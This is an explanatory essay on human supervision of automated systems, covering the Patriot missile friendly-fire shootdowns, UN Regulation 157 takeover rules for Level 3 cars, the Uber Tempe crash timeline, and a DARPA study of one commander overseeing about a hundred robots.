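
Hawley traces the deaths to decisions made long before the war. The Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error, and there would have been no friendly jets at that height. The Patriot worked in much more crowded airspace. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

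When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use this mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in the system. According to NBC News, the military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds.

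Hawley calls the underlying mistake "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without regard for the effect on the remaining operators. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants, where operators were left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. The Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to which tasks were left to operators, whether operators could do them, or how to train operators for them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

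After 1991, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in important crew positions. Crews trained on fixed routines, so they became good at following the system's recommendations but had little practice at questioning them. Hawley argues that a poorly trained operator may be little more than "a warm body" at the console, which makes the weapon fully automatic in practice even if regulations require human control.

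A warning Hawley gave 11 years before the war, in an unpublished first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, supports this explanation. According to Hawley, a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the warning had predicted everything that happened. But the praise comes from Hawley's own account, and he concedes that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing.

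### Faulty classification and missing links

One could also blame the equipment, because if the Patriot had classified the Tornado correctly, or the transponder had worked, the lieutenant would not have had to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because its links to other radars were weak.

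Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have substantially reduced the risk, since they would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. This is a serious objection to relying on training, but the RAF board's finding about delay counts against it in the Tornado's case. The Patriot crew needed only a reason to suspect that the computer might be wrong in order to wait, but they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

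Missing identification explains even less of the second shootdown, because White's jet was responding to identification queries. A false track started the sequence, but the launch would not have happened if the tactical director had kept the batteries' firing mode in mind. These crews needed an override because of technical faults, and Hawley's account helps explain why they did not use one.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, engineers set the requirements first and let operators test the result only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Hawley makes the same complaint, so the two disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done with the system as it was. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, extends the argument to AI weapons, claiming that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set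 by the time a military fields one.

Ding's clearest example of a design fault is a display on the USS Vincennes, the Navy ship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported it as descending, like an attacking aircraft. The display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so the crew had to calculate it during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. One of the system's engineers had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. It would have removed the need for this calculation, which more training might only have helped the crew do faster.

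### Automation bias

In his study, Hawley concluded that Patriot operators had shown automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. This bias can cause people to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes an experiment in which eighty students monitored gauges and responded to certain events in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always accurate, and half the students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it on the same events. Students with the aid also followed wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted.

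The students had nothing at stake. Soldiers who expect to die if they miss a missile might check more carefully, or they might be even less willing to doubt a warning. The Patriot crews also had no equivalent of the gauges. The lieutenant asked for other evidence and got none that settled the question, so "automation bias" describes the Army's general faith in the system better than it describes the lieutenant's decision. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort after the launch, but two batteries appeared to agree, which would have reassured even a sceptical operator.

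*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" to address this problem. Under its definition, a decision to shoot or not to shoot must come from conscious problem solving, and merely accepting the recommendation does not count.

### Changes after the shootdowns

The Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriots, reacted to the second shootdown by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each launch. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriots out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

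The Army later tested a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, meant to give a larger team a fuller picture of the airspace and take firing decisions away from two people in a van. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

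The results were mixed. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of upgraded software, and Army evaluators concluded that training did not fully prepare operators for the new version. In 2017, he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient.

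A more recent Navy case shows that a crew can also fail to order a stop even when it has time. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A faster computer or a better-placed button would not have helped unless someone understood the call and acted on it.

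### Rules on human control

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

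The order that killed White would be hard to reconcile with the last two requirements, since the tactical director lost track of the firing mode and activated a function by accident. But the word "appropriate" is flexible, and the directive exempts certain human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the special senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Hawley is sceptical of such policies. In his experience, an earlier requirement for positive human control had little effect on air defence because nobody had clearly defined it.

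In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them, including the Patriot. They argue that human control has become meaningless in some situations because operators cannot deliberate at the speed of the system, and because each new automated function has left them slightly less to decide. They also argue that militaries have come to regard this reduced role as normal without ever openly agreeing to it.

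Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and can scrutinise the system's decisions. They also want operators to be able to abort an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the launch but met none of the first three conditions. However, Bode and Watts chose their four systems because those systems had failed, so the cases can show that human control is sometimes nominal, but not how often operators prevent mistakes.

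The military argues that requiring operators to approve every shot can be as dangerous as trusting the machine, because they may be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation for such attacks. That is a good reason to have an automatic mode, but it does little to justify leaving it on. The Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, surrounded by thousands of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board considered their largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and called for more operator control.

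No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, but governments have discussed them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it has been central to the debate. The experts' drafts, however, have referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which could allow air defence crews a smaller role than other operators. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution on further talks, but it does not bind them to change any weapon.

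## Drivers who must take back control of automated cars

Unlike an air defence crew, which is on duty in front of a screen when it has to make a decision, the driver of an automated car may be reading the news when the car needs a human to take over. The driver may not have looked at the road for several minutes.

The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation in levels, and the level determines how drivers learn that they need to take over. In a Level 3 car, the driver may do other things until the car alerts them. A Level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time and notice problems without any alert.

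### The rules for a takeover request

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping. The system steers and controls speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

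A takeover begins with a "transition demand". The system has to issue one as soon as it detects a fault or an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds.

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both, and turns off entertainment on its built-in screens |
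| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Keeps its hazard lights on and stays where it is until the driver acts |

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down but normally should not stop unless something is blocking the road. After a severe failure, it may immediately begin to stop.

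The regulation calls the automatic stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car should generally brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If it can change lanes by itself, it heads for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Only cars that can change lanes in this manoeuvre may use the system above 60 km/h. The driver can still take over until the car stops.

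At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in 10 s and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². It therefore has to issue the takeover demand at least about 520 m before a motorway exit. But at that speed the regulation only requires the sensors to detect objects up to 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in about 4 s. If a stationary lorry comes into range, there may be no time for a 10-second handover.

When only braking harder than 5 m/s² would prevent a collision, the regulation requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself, braking fully if necessary. This follows Bainbridge's advice to leave failures that develop within a few seconds to an automatic response. The driver's job is to take over when the system is approaching its limits and there is still time to respond.

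### Wheel, pedals and driver monitoring

A driver can also override the system without waiting for a demand to take over. Turning the wheel overrides the steering if the driver turns it hard enough and for long enough to rule out an accidental nudge. The driver can override the system's control of the speed by braking harder than the system does.

Braking switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver brakes with their hands off the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. If braking alone switched the system off, a driver who stamped on the brake in alarm could leave the car with nobody steering.

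The driver can also turn the automation off with a switch. Unlike a factory's emergency stop, this switch may require a double press, because turning off the automation by accident at 130 km/h could kill someone. The driver must have control of the steering when the system switches off.

The regulation makes one exception to the driver's priority. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or block that input. This could prevent a startled driver from swerving into a lorry, but it could also block a sensible swerve if the sensors have missed the reason for it.

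A driver must be present and awake to take over. The system issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It also checks for signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it detects fewer than two of these in the previous 30 s, it gives a warning, followed by a transition demand within 15 s. If a driver fainted just after passing the check, the system could take 45 s to issue the demand, and the car could take another 10 s to start stopping. The delay is less alarming than it sounds because the car would be driving itself in the meantime.

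These signs show only that the driver is awake. A Level 3 driver is allowed to watch a film, and someone engrossed in one still blinks and moves their head. The test for handover is stricter. If the driver responds to the demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system switches off only after confirming that they are looking at the road or mirrors or have turned their head towards the driving task.

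### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of evidence on takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Each study measured the time from an alert, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

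Much of this range reflects how much time drivers had to take over. The fastest responses came in urgent situations, while the slowest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 s longer on average. They may have used the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat.

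| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Having closed eyes before the takeover | 1.19 s slower |
| Having other traffic around | 0.49 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Participants in most of the experiments took over more than once, and practice makes drivers faster, so someone who is first asked to take over after months of uneventful commuting will probably be slower than the overall average.

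*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined takeovers in which nothing was wrong, whereas most experiments put people under time pressure. In a simulator, 26 people "drove" an automated car at 70 mph (113 km/h), sometimes while reading a newspaper. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those with something else to do were slower, and their times varied more.

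Under Regulation 157, a car could already have begun to stop before the slowest of these drivers took over. An alarm that grew stronger might have made them hurry, but Eriksson and Stanton did not want designers to rely on that. They warned that a short lead time, such as 7 s, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in situations that had been safe.

In a more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that takeover times are usually skewed, with a substantial minority of drivers taking much longer than average. A time budget based on the average would be too short for these drivers. They recommend that the car predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer. They advise against giving everyone a very long warning, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

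They also cite data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, averaging only 1.14 s. People testing cars for a manufacturer are probably watching the road and expecting to step in, so this average does not necessarily mean that ordinary drivers do better in real cars than in simulators.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control in most experiments, but the averages make it look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, and that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They therefore declined to recommend any time budget as safe.

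### Why a fast reaction is not a safe takeover

Researchers often count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. In *Highly automated driving*, a December 2025 simulator study, drivers only had to press a button on the steering wheel. Drivers can do any of these things before they understand what is happening.

A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues found studies in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers also tend to respond fastest when a crash is close, so an experiment that gives them less time may produce shorter takeover times but worse driving.

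Drivers can steer unsteadily long after they first touch the wheel. In the simulator experiment reported in *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 s to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The driver is legally and physically in control throughout, but has less room for error than someone who has been driving all along.

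*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), a simulator study with 30 drivers, measured drivers' first reaction separately from their later control of the car. The first reaction took 3.12 s on average and did not vary significantly with how far drivers could see, how closely they were following another car or how that car's speed was changing. The last two factors did affect how long drivers took to bring the car under control.

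Under Regulation 157, the system may reduce its steering support gradually after the handover while the driver gets used to steering again, and automatic emergency braking must stay on. The system must not switch straight to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. That switch could leave a driver believing that the car was still driving itself.

### Designing the alert

Sound and vibration work faster than a visual signal alone. In the few studies that compared them directly, Zhang and colleagues found that either one saved 1.41 s on average, as one would expect if the driver is looking at something else. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) also describes visual signals as slower, but notes that they can convey more information and help drivers adapt to the situation on the road. A sensible alert therefore uses sound or vibration to get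 the driver's attention and a display to explain the problem.

An alert's content may matter as much as how it gets the driver's attention. According to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), earlier experiments found that drivers took over sooner when the alert told them what to do. More information about the hazard improved their situation awareness, as measured by their eye movements. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts showing the direction of the hazard did not affect takeover time, but they thought such alerts might still improve the quality of the takeover.

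More information also takes longer to read. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026) tested displays that show information in the driver's view of the road, either all at once or in steps over 7 s. Participants fixated on the takeover information fewer times when it appeared in steps. But less of it was visible for part of that time, and participants watched a recorded video with no car to control, so the experiment cannot establish which display leads to better driving.

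A sleeping driver needs much more warning. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study, participants lay in a reclined seat and some were allowed to sleep. At the takeover request, the seat moved upright and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 s. A tone sounded every 5 s and then continuously for the last 5 s, after which the car stopped. Regulation 157's minimum warning is only 10 s, but the monitoring system it requires is supposed to alert drivers before they have been asleep for long.

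Many other experiments allow less time than the regulation. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025) gave drivers 4 or 5 s at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Such studies are useful for emergencies, but an alert that works best when drivers have 4 s could alarm them needlessly when they have 10 s.

Keeping phones out of drivers' hands will probably achieve more than better alerts. Holding a device slowed drivers far more than a hands-free visual task did, and although the regulation requires the car to turn off a film on its own screen, it cannot require the same of a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend mounted displays for entertainment where a takeover could be urgent, and they favour training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert.

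### The Tempe crash

A separate United Nations regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which count as Level 2 because they perform only part of the driving. Drivers using these systems have to notice problems themselves. The operator of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 also had to do this. The car was designed to drive itself along a fixed route, but Uber relied on the operator to watch the road and step in.

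*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the timeline of the crash. At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. The automated car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
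|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman about 107 m ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
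| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Switches off | Steers left |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators said they met such pedestrians while testing.

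Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the operator did not know about it, and it used up most of the remaining time.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. By a simple calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h if it had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact. The actual speed would have been somewhat higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software also limited how fast they could do so, but the collision would still have been much less violent.

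The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

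The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 s straight. She turned the wheel about a second after she finally looked up. This was much faster than the average takeover in the experiments, but it did not change the outcome.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the woman and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The average takeover time of 2.72 s is within that range, so some attentive drivers would probably have braked too late to stop, but they would have hit her at a lower speed.

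According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision of operators. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second person from each test car, which left one operator to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

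Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's new software started braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact, and the car avoided the woman.

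### Can drivers serve as the fallback?

The operator broke Uber's rules, but the NTSB doubted that rules were enough to prevent distraction. It considered hers a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works, and described humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People also become worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode, so she had little reason from experience to think she needed to keep watching.

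The case for relying on drivers is stronger when the car alerts them first. Most people in the experiments responded within a few seconds, and they improved after a single takeover. Under Regulation 157, the car also keeps driving while it waits for a response, and stops if there is none. A driver who is slow to take over at a motorway exit may cause a traffic jam, but nobody's life depends on their reaction.

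Stopping can be dangerous, especially in a live lane. Drivers who rarely drive may also lose the skills they need, as Bainbridge warned, and a car is most likely to request help in bad weather or at confusing roadworks. These are good reasons to make takeover requests rare and early. A driver can still be a useful fallback, but the car must be able to manage without one.

The evidence supports relying on drivers to handle problems that the car can predict well in advance. It does not support relying on them, as Uber relied on its operator in Tempe, to respond to a hazard a few seconds away, with or without an alert.

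### Level 3 cars and the UN's wider rules

According to United Nations treaty records, Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The United States and China are not parties and make their own rules. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, describes these systems as among the first on the market that let drivers of passenger cars safely hand over control. Great Britain keeps a list of the vehicles it recognises as self-driving.

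Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for a Level 3 system that worked at up to 60 km/h. However, it left Level 3 driving out of the S-Class it revised in January 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for use on certain roads.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving systems. The rules go beyond lane keeping on motorways and cover vehicles with no driver on board, where no one can take over from the driver's seat.

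## One commander and a hundred robots in the DARPA field exercises

In November 2021, at the US Army base of Fort Campbell, one person at a time commanded a swarm of drones and ground robots as they searched a mock town, with about a hundred machines in some sessions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines how hard the commanders had to work and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

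This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A hundred robots is far more than the standard formula would give for one operator's capacity.

### The fan-out formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. A common version depends on two times, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008) define in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level.

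Suppose the operator spends 10 s instructing a robot, which then works alone for 60 s. In those 60 s, the operator can instruct six more robots for 10 s each before the first one needs attention again, which makes seven robots in all. In general, the operator can serve NT/IT other robots while the first works alone, so the fan-out (FO) is

FO = NT / IT + 1

The same result follows from the share of attention that each robot takes, which Olsen and Goodrich call "robot attention demand" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Here each robot takes 10 s out of every 70 s, or one seventh of the operator's time, so seven robots take all of it.

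This schedule works only if no robot ever has to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 10 s for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to 60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4. This is a cautious estimate, since the operator may be helping another robot during those 10 s.

Robots sometimes wait because the operator is busy with another problem, since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, and sometimes because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays while 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the delays in the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67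 per cent, depending on how much the computer helped.

The 36 per cent cut came from a version with a veto, in which the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 s. Even with so little to do, operators missed problems that the computer did not handle. They struggled most with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to reschedule them. They spent so much time improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so these results are more useful as a warning about distracting advice than as a ranking of designs.

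*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both predicted too many robots. It argues that "neglect time" mixes up how long a robot can really work alone with how long the operator thinks it can. If a robot can manage for 60 s but the operator checks it after 30 s, the operator wastes attention. If the operator waits for 90 s, the robot goes without help for 30 s. The worse the operator's estimate, the further the real fan-out falls below what the robots would allow.

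Cummings and Mitchell's formula assumes that the robots are identical, do independent jobs and need attention one at a time. At 10 s per interaction, a fan-out of 100 would require each robot to work unattended for 990 s, or 16.5 minutes, between interactions. Many of the drones at Fort Campbell had to land for a new battery sooner than that.

An operator can control more robots in a swarm than the formula allows because one command can direct many of them. If one 10-second command gives ten robots a minute's work, the operator can keep seven groups, or 70 robots, busy. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises older fan-out models for covering only one-to-one interaction. But the old limit applies again when robots need individual help. If 20 drones get stuck and each needs 10 seconds of attention, the last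 one waits for more than three minutes.

### The virtual sand table

The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led CCAST, the team in Adams and colleagues' study. The team's drones and wheeled robots were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that represented clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle by Bluetooth, and it then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it.

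The commander worked in a cinder-block building, out of sight of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model, like a sand table. The commander could turn, move and enlarge the model with two hand controllers. A flat map could not easily have shown the sides of buildings, where many tags were, or the height of the drones.

When the commander pointed at a vehicle, a symbol showed its type, equipment, battery level and current task, and whether its position data were up to date. An always-visible display showed the number of available vehicles and the state of their data links. A list of tasks in progress appeared to the commander's left, and a list of hazards appeared to the right. The system also used sounds and spoken messages, such as "Surveil failed".

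The commander had no live video from the vehicles. The team had tried it in earlier exercises but found it not very useful outdoors, because the images were poor, the network had little capacity and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors, the vehicles had no contact at all. The commander therefore relied on the symbols to know what the swarm was doing.

### Tactics and mission plans

Commanders gave orders as "tactics", ready-made behaviours such as watching a building from outside or exploring its interior. They could choose the vehicles themselves or let a program called the dispatcher pick suitable ones nearby. The dispatcher turned the tactic into instructions for each vehicle, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The headset showed vehicles with the same tactic as a group in a common colour, and the commander could handle each group as one object.

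The team wrote mission plans for larger operations and tested them in simulation beforehand. A typical plan sent vehicles to gather information across the town, used that information to find an important target, and then secured the target. The commander started each phase with a signal, which appeared in the headset as a red button under a raised cover. One signal could launch dozens of vehicles, so the plans usually had separate signals for different parts of the town to reduce the risk of midair collisions.

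This arrangement moved much of the commander's work to before the mission, when there was time to think. It also made the plans rigid. One commander said there was no real way to change a plan's structure when new threats appeared. The commander had to create new tactics by hand, which took far more effort than sending a signal.

### Ways to intervene

Commanders could intervene with a single vehicle, a group or the whole plan.

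| Command | What happens | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A vehicle halts | Stop |
| Return to launch | A vehicle goes back to the launch area | Redirect |
| Nudge | A blocked vehicle moves a set distance, then plans a new route | Redirect |
| End a tactic | The current task ends for the vehicles doing it | Stop |
| New tactic | Vehicles get a different task | Redirect |
| Withhold a signal | The next phase of the plan does not begin | None, since the commander is only withholding consent |

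The commander could stop a vehicle or send it back in one step from a menu that opened beside it, but first had to find that vehicle among a hundred. Ending a tactic from the list on the left avoided this search and applied to the whole group. None of these commands gave the commander manual control of a vehicle, and a commander steering one drone by hand could hardly have supervised the rest.

The commander had only seconds to respond when a drone was falling, but had more time when vehicles blocked one another, which often happened after a large launch. Blocked vehicles first tried to find a way out by themselves, and the commander usually gave them time to do so. Some swarms do better when the operator waits before giving another command. A blocked drone could wait for a while, although its battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

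The vehicles detected obstacles, while the commander looked for stalled tasks and missing data. Staff outside acted as safety spotters and communicated by walkie-talkie. If they needed the commander to respond, the researcher running the workload study passed on the message. The commander therefore did not have to listen to the radio, but the relay added a delay between seeing a danger and stopping the vehicle.

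Drones returned to the launch area and landed after they finished a task or an enemy tag neutralised them, while ground robots that finished a task waited where they were. These defaults were sensible for an exercise because they required nothing from the commander, but the commander could not change them while a vehicle was out of contact inside or behind a building.

### Half an hour of overload

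Adams and colleagues collected data on two commanders over 12 shifts. The commanders wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used the previous half-minute of data to estimate each commander's mental, physical, hearing and speaking workload, and combined these with a figure for visual workload. A combined score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

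The researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 16.9 hours. Of these, 377 indicated overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes. Adams and colleagues give this as 3.2 per cent, although 377 out of 12,181 is closer to 3.1 per cent. No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

They also write that the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently". This is consistent with the 3 per cent figure because the episodes were mostly short and spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The longest lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

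The average also hides large differences between shifts.

| Shift | Vehicles | Estimates in overload | Time in overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 5 of 574 | 0.4 min | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 6.0 min | 9.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 | 10.6 min | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Changed during the shift | 76 of 1,250 | 6.3 min | 6.1% |
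| All 12 shifts | | 377 of 12,181 | 31.4 min | 3.1% |

The two shifts on 11 November took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, and the same person commanded both. The commander spent much longer in overload with 26 vehicles than with 80. Two shifts cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the number of robots is a poor guide to the commander's workload.

On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16.2 per cent of that time, or nearly six minutes. A commander overloaded for that much of the time may well miss a problem that has to be solved within seconds. For overrides, the share of overload during a busy launch therefore matters more than the 17-hour average, which includes long waits for the network to start working.

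### What caused the overload

Creating tactics by hand was a common cause of high workload, especially when the commander had to pick out individual vehicles. Both commanders mentioned this. The dispatcher normally picked the vehicles, but it did not distinguish real ones from simulated ones. In one session, the team wanted to launch only simulated drones, so the commander had to search the launch area for them one by one, knowing that a mistake could endanger the staff outside. The commander described feeling "red lined", or at the limit. A setting to exclude all real vehicles from the dispatcher's choice would have removed most of this work and made such a mistake much less likely.

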